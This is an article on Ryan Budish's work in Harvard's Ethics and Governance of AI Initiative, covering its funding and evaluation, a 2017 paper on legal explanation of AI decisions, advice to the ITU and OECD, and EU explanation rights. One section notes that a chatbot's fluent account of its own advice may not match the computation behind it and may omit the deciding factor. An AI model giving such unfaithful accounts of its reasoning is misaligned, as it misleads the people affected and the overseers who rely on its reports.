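# Ryan Budish and the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center

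## The Initiative and Budish's post at the Berkman Klein Center

Ryan Budish is a lawyer who worked on the governance of artificial intelligence at Harvard University's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society. He was an assistant research director there during the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, which the Center ran jointly with the MIT Media Lab. The Initiative lasted from 2017 to 2022 and was both a research programme and a philanthropic fund. It paid out about $23 million for work on how societies should develop, use and regulate AI.

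Budish's part in the Initiative is of interest because he worked with both academic researchers and the people writing rules. He co-wrote a 2017 paper on when the law should require an explanation of an AI system's decision, took part in the Center's advice to governments and international bodies between 2018 and 2020, and, as sole author, published an article in 2021 on how regulators should measure the risks of AI. Much of the Initiative's output is credited to a team or an institution, so his share of it has to be pieced together and in places can't be determined from the evidence.

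### From law firm to assistant research director

Budish studied law at Harvard, where he was an editor of the *Harvard Law Review*. According to the Berkman Klein Center's alumni page, he clerked in Cleveland for Judge Karen Nelson Moore of the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit, and was an associate at the law firm Covington & Burling in Washington, where he worked on privacy, media, technology and health care matters.

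He joined the Center in 2011 as a fellow and as project director of Herdict, a service that collected internet users' reports of websites they could not reach. In 2014 Cyber Dialogue, a conference on internet policy, still listed him in both roles and described his recent research as focused on transparency reporting, in which companies publish how often governments ask them for user data. He later became a senior researcher and then an assistant research director. None of his published biographies gives the date of the last promotion, so it is unclear whether he held that title when the Initiative opened.

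Budish worked on internet policy before he took up AI. An old biography on LittleSis, a database of people in business and government, credits him with leading initiatives on internet censorship, corporate transparency about government surveillance, and "multistakeholder" governance, in which governments, companies and civil society groups make decisions together. The Center's alumni page has nearly the same sentence, with the ethics and governance of AI added at the front of the list. He approached AI as an internet lawyer who had spent years on disclosure and the design of governance groups.

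Budish was an assistant research director at the Center, but the heading of his entry on the AI website of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), *Ryan Budish*, wrongly lists him as "Executive Director". The text below the heading gives the lower title, as do the Center's alumni page and *Ryan Budish*, his contributor biography on the legal news site Lawfare. Budish (2021) also signs *AI’s Risky Business* as "Former Assistant Director for Research". Urs Gasser was executive director when the fund made its first grants in 2017, and he is quoted with that title in the Berkman Klein Center's *The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund Commits $7.6 Million*.

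The article describes him as "former" and its file is dated 10 August 2021, so he had left by then, though no source gives the month. He went to Meta as a privacy and public policy manager, working on data portability, interoperability and emerging technologies such as AI. The Center warns that its alumni pages may be out of date, so he may have changed jobs since.

### How the Initiative raised and spent its money

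The donors announced the $27 million fund on 10 January 2017 in the Omidyar Network's *MIT Media Lab and Harvard’s Berkman Klein Center to be anchor institutions* (2017). Harvard Law School named five of the donors: the Knight Foundation, the Omidyar Network, the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, and Jim Pallotta, founder of the investment company Raptor Group.

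The fullest later account is a 2022 review of the whole programme by Etulain, Barry and Horváth of the research firm Caribou Digital (the Initiative evaluation). It gives a slightly smaller total of $26 million raised by 2017: $10 million from Hoffman, $10 million from Luminate (a philanthropic organisation founded by the Omidyar Group), $5 million from Knight and $1 million from Hewlett. Pallotta is not on this list or on the later list of funders on the Initiative's page for grant applicants. Neither source explains what became of his contribution. The $26 million figure is safer to use because it comes with a breakdown.

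Martin Tisné of Luminate told the evaluators that in 2016 the field "hadn't taken shape at all", and the Initiative's structure fits that account. The Miami Foundation managed the money. An 18-member steering committee, with six voting members, began work in October 2017. It hired a director, Tim Hwang, to oversee every grant and coordinate the choice of projects with the Center and the Media Lab. The committee wanted to make decisions quickly, as opportunities arose, and without much formal procedure, an approach the evaluators call a "Silicon Valley mindset".

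The Initiative distributed money in three ways. The Center and the Media Lab, as its anchor institutions, received annual grants for their own projects. Network grants went to organisations that Hwang or the anchor institutions already knew. The Challenge Fund, the only open competition, was a 2019 call for small experimental projects on AI and the news.

| Kind of grant | Awards | Total | Average award | Share of all money |
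|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual grants to the anchor institutions | 5 | $14,482,436 | $2.9 million | 62% |
| Network grants | 29 | $8,093,448 | $279,000 | 35% |
| Challenge Fund | 7 | $750,000 | $107,000 | 3% |

The three totals add up to $23,325,884, which the Initiative distributed among 39 grantees for 42 projects. Two grantees received 62% of this, and the other 37 shared $8.8 million. The anchor institutions, which received funding themselves, also helped to find recipients for the network grants. Universities and their research centres received 80% of the money, and only six grantees were outside the United States. Etulain and colleagues concluded that the Initiative could have done more to support a wider range of institutions and countries.

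The Center was the largest recipient, with $8,314,773 for 2017 to 2019, or roughly $2.8 million a year. The Media Lab received $6,167,663 over two years. Five smaller grants to other Harvard programmes, including the Shorenstein Center and the law school's programme on armed conflict, totalled $1.3 million.

The explanation paper appeared in November 2017, during the Center's funded years. Budish's risk article appeared in August 2021, well after those years had ended and after the Center had sent its final narrative report to the funders in May 2020. The author's note to the article thanks seven people and mentions no grant. The Initiative as a whole was still running when the article appeared, but that timing alone doesn't make it an Initiative product.

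### The Center's research tracks and Budish's place in them

The Berkman Klein Center's *Annual Report Academic Year 2017–2018* (2020) puts the Initiative first in its executive summary, ahead of diversity and strategic planning. The Initiative began with the use of AI in autonomous vehicles, criminal and social justice, and media and information quality. The Center then added themes common to all three, including global governance, diversity and inclusion, and transparency and explanation. For instance, both a court's risk score and a driverless car raise the question of what an affected person is entitled to know.

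All of this concerned systems already in use or close to it. Gasser told The Harvard Crimson's *Get Smart* in February 2017 that the Center was "less focused on the longer-term risks of 'Big AI'", by which he meant the human-like machines of science fiction. (The emphasis has since shifted somewhat. In Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Expert*, the Center's executive director in 2026, Alexander Pascal, describes work there on how society could cope with rogue AI agents.)

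Christopher Bavitz, a Harvard law professor, led the Initiative's track on algorithms and justice, according to Schmitt's *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence on human rights*. The Berkman Klein Center's *Algorithms and Justice* (2018) covers government bodies' growing use of AI and other algorithms in their decisions. The track on global governance was for policymakers. Its staff asked how to narrow the knowledge gap between technologists and officials, which existing governance tools could apply to AI, and how academics could help build a forum for the global debate. The Berkman Klein Center's *AI: Global Governance and Inclusion* names Gasser and Sandra Cortesi as the people behind this track and does not list Budish.

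His own alumni page, however, links him to that track and to a second one, on transparency and explainability. The OECD's biography supports this, listing his research areas as global governance, corporate and multistakeholder governance, and algorithmic transparency and accountability. These pages are good evidence of where he worked but rather poor evidence of what he did there, since none of his biographies describes the duties of an assistant research director. The Center says he "led significant initiatives" on AI ethics and governance, without naming one, and worked closely with staff, fellows, faculty and outside partners. Lawfare describes his leadership in much the same words, and the OECD's page shares whole phrases with the Center's. The three look like versions of one text, so their agreement adds little evidence.

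The phrase about leading initiatives most likely means that Budish managed particular projects on the Center's staff, below the faculty and the executive director. He did not lead the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative itself. Hwang directed the fund, and Gasser ran the Center. The biographies don't give the names of Budish's projects, their budgets or the number of people involved.

In November 2017 and February 2018, a group of Harvard and MIT faculty, staff and researchers sent open letters to the Massachusetts legislature about actuarial risk assessment tools. These are statistical scores courts use to estimate, for example, how likely a defendant is to commit another offence before trial. The Center lists both letters among Budish's publications but does not say who drafted them and who signed them.

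The annexes of the Initiative evaluation are the obvious place to look for more. One of them sets out what the Center did with its $8.3 million. The list includes:

- a global symposium on AI and inclusion, and fellowships for technologists and researchers;
- a comparison of published AI principles, a report on AI and human rights, and work on accountability under the rule of law;
- briefings for US state attorneys general, policy primers on autonomous vehicles and three university courses;
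- art exhibitions, advice to international bodies, and talks with Facebook about content moderation.

The Center's entry names no staff, so Budish's absence from it is not evidence about his role. The bibliography in another annex has 256 items from 30 grantees and lists Budish as a co-author of one work, the explanation paper, which the evaluators entered twice by mistake. This is a weak test of how much he contributed, because Etulain and colleagues call the bibliography a sample and credit some items to the Center as a body. One such item is *Data Commons Version 1.0*, a 2018 framework for managing the data that AI projects need, which the Center also links to from Budish's page. A staff member could do a good deal of work on outputs like that without being listed as an author.

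### What the evaluation found, and on whose word

The Miami Foundation hired Caribou Digital to evaluate the Initiative in August 2021, when the money was nearly gone. The evaluators read more than 200 documents from the foundation's files, mostly proposals, grant agreements and grantees' reports. They sent a survey to 37 of the 39 grantees and got eight responses. They asked 37 people for interviews and completed 30, of which 25 were with grantees, three with the Center and the Media Lab, and two with outside organisations that knew the Initiative.

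Their overall verdict was favourable. The grantees had produced more than 250 publications and over a dozen software tools. Fourteen grantees gave examples of informing governments or companies, and ten linked their work to a specific change in policy or practice. Seven, which together received 6% of the money, reported no results beyond their outputs. Academic influence was very uneven. In a random sample of 45 research pieces, about a third had five citations or fewer and another third had 100 or more. The most cited had 985.

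The Initiative did worse at building a community, which had been one of its main aims. The anchor institutions had promised a "common roof" for people working on AI ethics, but nobody made an official effort to bring the funded projects together. The Center and the Media Lab also did not develop a sustained collaboration, even though the Initiative was a joint project.

The evidence for these positive findings is limited. Of the 30 interviews, 28 were with people from organisations the Initiative had funded, and most of the documents came from the same organisations. The survey received only eight replies, too few to correct for this. The Initiative had also never written down how its grants were supposed to lead to results, so the evaluators reconstructed a plan afterwards and judged the grants against it. They acknowledge the weakness, noting that most of their examples of informing policy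 were "offered or inferred, rather than explicitly measured". The evaluation may also have missed some results, because some grantees had signed confidentiality agreements with technology companies and could not talk about changes they had helped to bring about.

The Massachusetts letters are a small example of the problem. The evaluators report that the Center and the Media Lab urged legislators to study the pros and cons of pretrial risk scores more thoroughly, and that the legislation then changed in line with their recommendations. They cite the two institutions' own first-year reports and an interview with Joi Ito, a former director of the Media Lab, but no legislator. The claim may well be true, but this evidence all comes from the institutions that wanted the change. The evaluators also do not try to divide the credit among the people who signed the letters. The Oxford Internet Institute,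 another grantee, had better support for its claim that its fairness research had shaped a bias-testing tool at Amazon, because Amazon published an article crediting the Oxford paper.

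## 2017: the working group on explanation and the law

Budish co-wrote *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) with Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues. They recommended holding AI systems, for now, to roughly the standard of explanation that the law already applies to people.

Finale Doshi-Velez is a computer scientist at Harvard's engineering school, and Mason Kortz was at Harvard Law School's Cyberlaw Clinic. The Center's page for the paper credits the two as its authors, writing for a working group of ten that also included Budish and Bavitz. The members were lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists. Harvard Law School's citation, dated 6 November 2017, lists all ten as authors, with Budish third. The names after the first two are in alphabetical order, except that Budish comes before Bavitz. That could reflect a larger contribution or a sorting error, but the order alone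 is too little evidence to tell which. The paper doesn't identify who wrote which part, so Budish's share can't be separated from the rest.

The group wrote while legal scholars were arguing over whether the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gave people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. The group instead examined what explanations American law already requires from human decision-makers, and then whether a machine could provide them.

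### What counts as an explanation, and when the law wants one

The authors define an explanation as an account, understandable to a person, of how a decision-maker reached a particular conclusion from particular inputs. It should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases had different outcomes or two different cases had similar ones.

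Requiring an explanation is a narrower demand than requiring transparency. The working group sees no more reason to ask a company for the flow of bits through its software than to ask a judge for a record of the signals between her neurons. Much of its case that explanation is feasible depends on this distinction.

The working group finds that people generally expect an explanation when a decision has affected someone other than the decision-maker, it would be useful to know whether the decision was wrong, and there is some reason to suspect an error. The law follows this pattern only loosely. A judge can usually rule on a request for a hearing with little or no explanation, but must give reasons for a criminal sentence so that the defendant can challenge a mistake. A jury does not have to explain why it believed one witness over another, even when much depends on it. One justification is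 that jurors who had to explain themselves in public might choose popular verdicts over legally correct ones.

The authors attribute some of this variation to historical accident. Their eventual recommendation to treat machines like people is less simple than it sounds, because there is no single human standard to copy. It means adopting a patchwork of rules, including parts that nobody would design today.

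### A refused loan

To meet the same demand, an AI system would need to support what computer scientists call local explanation, which covers one decision rather than the whole system. The explanation would also need "counterfactual faithfulness," which means that if it attributes the decision to a factor, changing that factor should change the decision.

The paper uses loans as an example, and invented numbers show how the method works. Suppose a lender's system gives an applicant one point for each $1,000 of yearly income, subtracts 10 points for each missed payment, and approves anyone with 30 points or more. An applicant earns $38,000 and has missed two payments. An investigator who can't see the formula can still rerun the application with one or two details changed.

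| Version of the application | Points (hidden from the investigator) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| As submitted | 18 | Refused |
| Income raised to $45,000 | 25 | Refused |
| One missed payment | 28 | Refused |
| No missed payments | 38 | Approved |
| Income of $45,000 and one missed payment | 35 | Approved |
| Recorded gender switched | 18 | Refused |

The applicant can now get a useful answer. The application failed because of the missed payments. It would have succeeded with a clean record, but not with a modest raise alone. If the missed payments turn out to be a bookkeeping error, the applicant has good reason to expect the loan.

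The answer holds only for similar applicants. "No missed payments means approval" is true at $38,000 and false at $25,000. The authors include this limit in their formal condition, which requires that ỹ ≈ ŷ at x and for inputs near x, where ŷ is the AI system's output for a set of inputs x and ỹ is the output that the explanation's simple rule would predict. How near is a matter of judgement, and a company that chose its own test cases could choose ones that favour it. As a safeguard, the authors propose that policymakers demand evidence of which queries the company ran or, in some cases, an assurance that it used the explanation system properly.

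The authors argue that companies can explain decisions without giving up trade secrets, because the investigator never sees the formula. They recommend that regulators treat the explanation system as separate from the AI system, and suggest that some firms could specialise in explaining other firms' products.

If the result had changed in the last row's gender test, the investigator could reasonably say that gender played a role, and the working group thought that would be enough explanation for the law. The unchanged result doesn't clear the lender, because a system can reconstruct a person's age, gender or social class from other data, such as shopping patterns. The toy formula has too few inputs to include such a proxy, but a real system may have thousands. The working group therefore concluded that designers have to collect data on a protected characteristic to check that their system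 isn't using it. The group wanted the law to permit this and to forbid any other use of the data.

EU law has since moved in this direction. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. A new article lets companies that supply or use AI systems process sensitive personal data to find and correct bias, but only where other data, including synthetic data, would not work. They may not pass the data on, and they must delete it once they have corrected the bias. The AI Act already gave suppliers of high-risk systems a similar permission, which the amendment extended to other systems and to the organisations using them.

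### What is easier and harder for a machine

A doctor who gave no reasons for a diagnosis can usually supply them a year later if the patient sues, but a machine can do this only if its designers arranged for it to store the relevant data. A court can weigh the burden of a human explanation when somebody asks for one, while a company has to decide whether an AI system's explanations are worth the burden as it builds the system, before anyone has complained.

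Lawsuits make this worse, since the parties often learn only after the event which factors matter. If a lender never recorded its customers' ages, nobody can readily work out which of its data served as a proxy for age. The authors suggest that the parties could agree on a substitute measure, or that engineers could quickly train the system to estimate the missing factor. Failing that, courts can already draw conclusions against a party that kept poor records, or hold it liable.

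Raw inputs are another difficulty. A lender's form records income directly, but someone has to train a system to turn a camera's pixels into ideas that a person would recognise. Testing a face-recognition system for gender bias by the loan method would require a second face, identical to the first except in gender, and it isn't obvious what that face would look like.

In other respects the machine has the advantage. It can store its inputs and outputs exactly and repeat a decision on request, while human memory fades and people misreport their own reasons. Public opinion also doesn't put pressure on a machine, so the argument for shielding juries doesn't apply.

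### The alternatives, the cost and the recommendation

Explanation is one of several ways to hold a system to account, and the working group doesn't always prefer it. A mathematical proof is better where engineers can fully state both a problem and its solution, though few real situations are that well defined. People trust encryption because of such proofs, without needing an explanation of each encrypted message. Statistical evidence suits cases where everyone agrees on what a good outcome is and can tolerate some bad ones while the evidence accumulates. If an automated landing system has fewer accidents than human pilots, there is a strong case for it even if no one can explain a given landing. Statistics can also expose discrimination that no single decision would reveal, such as a lender approving more men than women who are otherwise alike, but they can't show whether the lender treated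 one particular applicant unfairly. Explanation is most useful where the goals are unclear and the inputs may be wrong.

The working group had reservations about requiring explanations. Building a system that can explain its decisions takes engineering work, which is a heavier burden for small companies. A duty to explain could also push designers to reject an accurate system because nobody can put its workings into words, or push a doctor to drop a machine's good advice for a worse decision that is easier to defend in court. The group admitted that it lacked the data to measure these burdens. It assumed that they are significant in at least some cases and that the social benefit justifies only some of them, so it opposed both a universal duty to explain and having no duty at all. It would also let a system return "too complex" in a small proportion of cases.

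Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommend that an AI system be able to explain its decisions wherever the law would require a person to. Under this rule, companies can't use software to avoid explaining decisions, and they don't pay for explanations that the law would never have required of a person. The paper adds that society may later "wish to hold an AI to a different standard". Its last revision, in December 2019, kept the recommendation.

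### Systems that write their own explanations

The paper predates the chatbots that now explain their answers in fluent prose. If a bank employee asked one why it had advised refusing an applicant, it would generate a readable reply, but that reply might not describe the computation that produced the advice and could leave out the deciding factor.

By the working group's definition, a reply like that does not yet count as an explanation, but the group's test still works on it. If the model cites missed payments, the bank can delete them from the file and ask again. If the model still advises refusal, its stated reason was at best incomplete. The test takes more effort than in 2017, because a language model can give different answers to the same question, so the bank would have to run each version many times and compare rates of refusal. Changing one fact in a letter is also harder than changing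 one box on a form, because a fact such as an applicant's gender may show in her name, her pronouns and the school she attended.

The working group seems too confident that machines escape the biases of human explanation. That confidence fits a stored table of inputs and outputs much better than a model that learned to write from human text and then from people's ratings of its answers. The group's claim that explanation is feasible holds up for probing a model from outside, but it doesn't extend to a model's own account of itself.

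### Europe's right to an explanation

A different objection to the recommendation itself is that the standard of explanation applied to people may be too low for AI. A careless loan officer harms only the customers she handles, while a fault in a lender's software can affect every applicant. The working group gives a reasonable practical answer: regulators should start with a standard they understand and revise it as they learn how burdensome explanations are to provide. That answer becomes weaker as software makes more of the decisions.

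EU law departs from parity by granting rights to an explanation because a machine was involved, whether or not a human making the same decision would have owed one. The leading case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. Her credit score was in fact good, according to the legal blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment, or at least an adequate reason why it couldn't. The court that had to enforce this decision then asked the EU's highest court what information the firm had to disclose.

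The Court of Justice of the European Union answered on 27 February 2025, and its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises the answer. The firm must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

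The Court's position is close to the 2017 paper's. The judges wanted explanations to give the factors that mattered, saw the value of counterfactuals, and agreed that disclosing a system's inner workings is a poor substitute for explaining the decision. They were more concerned about trade secrets than the working group, which thought probing a system from outside would largely avoid the problem. The Court expects companies to keep claiming secrecy and requires them to show the disputed material to a regulator or a court, which decides what the customer may see. The words "actually applied" may also be a problem for the group's separate explanation system, because a simple rule that predicts the lender's decisions for similar customers is not necessarily the procedure the lender followed.

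The credit agency owed this explanation even though the phone company made the refusal. This is partly because the Court had held in 2023 that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to deal with someone, as the law firm Arthur Cox recounts in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*.

The AI Act adds a second right. *Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, lets a person ask the organisation using a high-risk system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right, so it will probably be used mainly in cases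 outside the GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions, such as those where an official makes the final decision based on a system's recommendation.

How much such an explanation must contain is open to dispute. The European Consumer Organisation (BEUC) argues in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that it should let people recognise breaches of the AI Act, such as biased data or a lack of human supervision, and then complain to a regulator. BEUC also wants companies to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request. Both demands go well beyond the 2017 paper, which focused on how the inputs affected the outcome and raised concerns about the burden of explaining everything. BEUC is a lobby group describing the guidelines it would like. Its argument from the Dun & Bradstreet case is plausible, but that ruling interpreted the GDPR, not the AI Act.

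It is also unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The Austrian Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025) gave the article's starting date as 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus did not change that date, which remains the general starting date in the amended timetable that Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces. But the Omnibus postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027 for the uses Article 86 covers, including credit assessment. The right could already exist, because the Act lists those uses. It seems more natural to read the Act as making no system legally high-risk until the classification rules apply, so that the right covers no systems before then, though the amended text doesn't settle the matter.

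Under the European Parliament and Council's amendment, the Act will apply to high-risk systems already in use before the postponed date only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030. On that wording, a bank could keep using an unchanged credit model from 2026 and never owe an explanation under Article 86. It would still have to answer under the GDPR if the model's score effectively decided the loan.

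## 2018 to 2020: advising governments and international bodies

After the explanation paper, most of Budish's traceable work was for officials. On 13 August 2018 he published an article about his recent conversations with policymakers. He wrote that many regulators "did not want or need a grand governance framework for AI" and instead wanted practical steps to start closing the gaps that worried them. The Berkman Klein Center's *Helping Global Policymakers Navigate AI’s Challenges and Opportunities* quotes the passage. The date comes from H2O's *Regulating Digital Technology*, an online reading list for first-year Harvard law students. Their teachers were still assigning the article in autumn 2020.

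In June 2019 Budish told the magazine Diversity in Action that people from many places and disciplines, including some outside science and engineering, should take part in the "entire life cycle of AI", from collecting data to using the finished product. The Berkman Klein Center's *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* reproduces the remark. In July 2020 he told Government Technology, a magazine for state and local officials, that people give up on understanding AI because it is so technical that it seems like magic. "It's not magic; it is something that people can understand," he said. The Center's *Ethics in the Balance* repeats this quotation. He said the Center could teach officials and introduce them to experts, who would help them think critically about how AI affected their work.

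In these remarks, the main obstacle is a gap in knowledge. Technologists know how the systems work and officials know what the law and public services require, but neither group knows enough of what the other knows. The remedy would then be teaching, introductions and mixed teams, more than a new body of law. The 2019 remark fits this description least well, because Budish also called for a wider range of people to build AI.

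Budish shared this idea with his employer, whose programme he was putting into plain language. In their April 2017 proposal for the Initiative's funding, quoted by Etulain and colleagues, the Center and the Media Lab named two problems: people who designed AI were cut off from people who understood its social and legal effects, and a small group of experts knew far more about the technology than the large population it would affect.

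### A toolbox for telecoms regulators

*Module on Setting the Stage for AI Governance* (Gasser, Budish and Ashar, 2018), a 31-page draft from July 2018, sets out what the practical steps might be. It was written for the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications. The ITU lists it in *Reports, papers and series for discussion during GSR-18* among the papers for that year's Global Symposium for Regulators, a meeting of the heads of national telecoms authorities. Gasser, Budish and Ashar signed as members of the Initiative, so this is clearly an Initiative product that Budish co-wrote, although the evaluators' bibliography doesn't credit him with it.

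The authors thought it unrealistic, and "in our view inadvisable", to build a single governance framework for AI at that point. They gave three reasons:

- Nobody had good evidence of AI's effects on society, or good measures of them beyond unemployment and GDP.
- Researchers were still working out which questions to ask. On online hate speech, for instance, they had not agreed on what counts as harmful or how many mistakes an automated filter may make.
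- Medicine, cars and data collection already had their own rules, which applied to AI whether or not anyone had written them with AI in mind.

Budish reported in his August article that regulators didn't want a grand framework, while the ITU paper gives reasons why they couldn't yet have had a good one. The ITU paper's argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on which regulators Budish happened to meet, and because the paper limits it to "the time being", so it could stop applying as evidence came in.

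Gasser and colleagues then sorted officials' worries into four areas and suggested tools for each.

| Worry | Example | Some of the suggested tools |
|---|---|---|
| Companies know far more than officials | After the San Bernardino shooting, two US senators proposed a bill that would in effect have banned secure web browsers | Short government postings for engineers, visits to AI laboratories, expert commissions |
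| Governments can't act alone | Driverless cars affect safety, traffic, jobs and the environment all at once | Public consultations, joint groups with companies and civil society, a shared vocabulary |
| AI may widen the digital divide | Lenders that score people by their phone use depend on local networks and digital skills | Public broadband, rural coverage conditions on spectrum licences, training outside the main cities |
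| Small firms and countries can't compete | Large companies use their data to improve products, which bring in more users and more data | Open data, technical standards, "sandboxes" where firms test products under relaxed rules |

Only the first worry is about officials' knowledge. Budish and his co-authors state that even if officials caught up completely, many of the best measures would still need the cooperation of the companies that control the technology. His written view was therefore broader than his press remarks suggest.

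Governments can't match technology companies' salaries, so the authors suggest offering engineers a temporary "tour of duty" and appealing to their sense of civic responsibility. They also advise regulators to prefer principles to rules. For example, a law requiring vehicles to keep a safe distance will outlast one requiring 200 feet. They recommend that countries where AI arrives late watch what happens elsewhere before acting.

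The toolbox is less helpful on how to choose among the tools. The authors acknowledge that some tools mean more regulation and others less, and that some rely on a government acting alone while others leave the decision to a group. They say this reflects real trade-offs, which is fair, but a regulator with a small budget would not learn from the paper which tool to try first. The authors drew the four worries from their interviews, policy documents and conversations at conferences, and they don't report how many officials raised each one.

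The passage on encryption cites a 2018 paper on which Budish was first author, and the advice on joint governance groups cites a 2015 study he co-wrote. But Gasser also co-wrote both, and six other people helped with research and writing, so the citations don't show who wrote what.

### The OECD's principles

The OECD's digital policy committee agreed in May 2018 to form an expert group to work out what a set of AI principles should cover. The group met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, according to OECD (2024). It reached a common understanding of what an AI system is and divided such a system's life into stages, according to the abstract of the OECD's paper on the group's work. The OECD reviewed the group's proposals and developed them into the final text.

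Forty-two countries adopted the principles on 22 May 2019: the OECD's 36 members at the time, plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania (OECD, 2019). The principles are guidelines for governments. The Berkman Klein Center's *What are the OECD Principles on AI?* (2019) summarises the five main ones. AI should benefit people and the planet, and it should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values. People should be able to understand and challenge its results. AI systems should be secure and safe throughout their lifetimes, and the organisations and individuals behind them should be accountable for how they work.

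In June 2019 the leaders of the G20 group of large economies welcomed a set of AI principles drawn from the text, according to the background note to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

Budish and Gasser both sat on the expert group. The OECD's membership list has 55 names, most from governments and others from business, trade unions and civil society. Budish and Gasser are among 13 "invited experts", alongside people from OpenAI, DeepMind and MIT. Budish isn't one of the four people listed as co-moderators of the subgroups on defining AI and on its life cycle. Neither the list nor the Center's account records which meetings he attended or what he proposed. He made his remark about the "entire life cycle of AI" a month after the countries adopted the principles. He may have picked up the phrase from the group, but it was common.

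The list gives his title as "Senior Researcher", while the Center's page from June 2019 lists him as "Assistant Director for Research". The Center may therefore have promoted him only in 2018 or 2019, well after the Initiative opened. This evidence is weak, because the list mistakenly gives Gasser the same title as Microsoft's representative, "Director, Technology Policy Group".

Budish's OECD profile lists him as a member of ONE AI, the OECD's later network of experts. *Guidelines for ONE AI members* (OECD, 2024) traces the network back to the success of the 2018 group.

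The effect of the Center's advice is harder to establish. Etulain and colleagues write that the Center's guidance to the group "resulted in high-level AI principles", though they describe the grantees' links to international policy changes as tentative. Their source is the Center's own interim report to its funders from January 2019. The expert group still had one meeting left, and the countries didn't adopt the principles until four months later. The report is therefore evidence that the Center was advising the group, but not of what the advice led to.

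The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US campaign group, also claimed credit. On the day of the announcement, it wrote in *OECD Announces AI Principles, 42 Nations Endorse* (2019) that civil society groups and its own Public Voice project had played "a key role". Its executive director, Marc Rotenberg, was on the same expert group. Both organisations may be right, but only drafts or minutes would show whose suggestions survived. The OECD certainly consulted Budish as one of its experts, but there is no good evidence for crediting him with any particular principle.

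### The United Nations plan

There is less evidence about Budish's work with the UN. His OECD profile says he contributed to the "creation of a System Wide Action Plan for AI". Etulain and colleagues describe what is probably the same document, a roadmap to help UN agencies use AI to advance the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's 17 targets on poverty, the environment and prosperity. The Center reported that it helped develop the roadmap, but the evaluators don't name the staff involved.

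In a note, they add that the Center had also advised the ITU's regulators' symposium and the UN's High Level Committee on Programmes, but they give no details. The 2018 toolbox gives some for the symposium. It also urges governments to collect data on how AI affects the development goals, so Budish was working on the subject at about the right time, though that doesn't show that any of his work reached the UN plan. A membership list from the body he advised supports his role in the OECD group, but the only evidence for his part in the UN plan is one line of a biography that probably came from him or the Center.

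### Meetings in Rio and with state attorneys general

In 2017 the Berkman Klein Center and the Institute for Technology and Society of Rio de Janeiro hosted a three-day symposium on AI and inclusion, with more than 170 participants from over 40 countries. The same year the Center launched the AGTech Forum, which briefed US state attorneys general and their staff on privacy, cybersecurity and AI. The Center reported that people from 36 offices attended the forum's first four meetings, and describes the forum as one of its direct channels to government. Its staff were also building a database of the risk assessment tools in use so that officials could compare them.

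None of these accounts names Budish, but he and his co-authors list the Rio symposium among the meetings from which they drew the four worries in the ITU paper. Joho the Blog's *Perspectives on community and AI* describes a smaller role for him at another event, where he and Amy Zhang demonstrated a very early version of the "AI Compass". The Center was building this guide to material on AI ethics and governance, again for people who didn't know where to start.

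The Center also told its funders that it had influenced Germany's AI strategy by advising the country's Digital Council, and that a report by its youth team had informed UNICEF's guidance on AI and children. The evidence is somewhat better that it influenced the Data Care Act, a 2018 US Senate bill that would have given internet companies a duty not to knowingly harm their users. The bill drew on an idea that Jonathan Zittrain, a co-founder of the Center, had helped develop, and press coverage noted that its sponsor had cited him. The evaluators don't link Budish to any of this.

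### What city employees can refuse

Budish's view that officials mostly lack knowledge can be checked against how they deal with AI. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025), Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024. Five of the cities couldn't develop AI themselves, so their main chance to control it was when they bought it.

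In a formal purchase, city staff can ask questions when they publish their requirements, score the competing bids and negotiate a contract. But cities get most of their AI in other ways. An employee buys a cheap subscription with a city purchasing card, signs up for a free tool, accepts a donated system or joins a contract that another government has already negotiated. Cities allow small purchases with little review because they use price as a rough measure of risk, which works poorly for AI. One employee used a free transcription tool that could have passed residents' information to its maker.

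Officials can make little use of what they know about a technology if they never hear that a department is buying it. An IT director whom the researchers call Adrian knew almost nothing about what other departments bought below a certain price. In another city, every employee had to file a request with the IT department before buying software. The same training would give reviewers in those two cities very different amounts of control.

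They also need the power to say no. One company told Rebecca, a data official, that basic facts about its model's performance were "proprietary". Her city required an AI review before any purchase, and she turned the product down. Reviewers elsewhere met similar refusals but couldn't block the purchases, and many went ahead. Some cities also couldn't switch off AI features that suppliers had added to software the cities already depended on.

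The study also partly supports Budish. Many employees, especially in smaller cities, didn't know what to ask. One team bought a chatbot without discussing the risk of wrong answers, and another obtained accuracy figures but couldn't tell whether they were good enough. After the interviews the researchers sent out teaching materials, and they report that these conversations often led cities to join networks of their peers, change how they bought AI or adopt new policies. This is close to what Budish told Government Technology would help, although the researchers are describing their own influence and give no figures.

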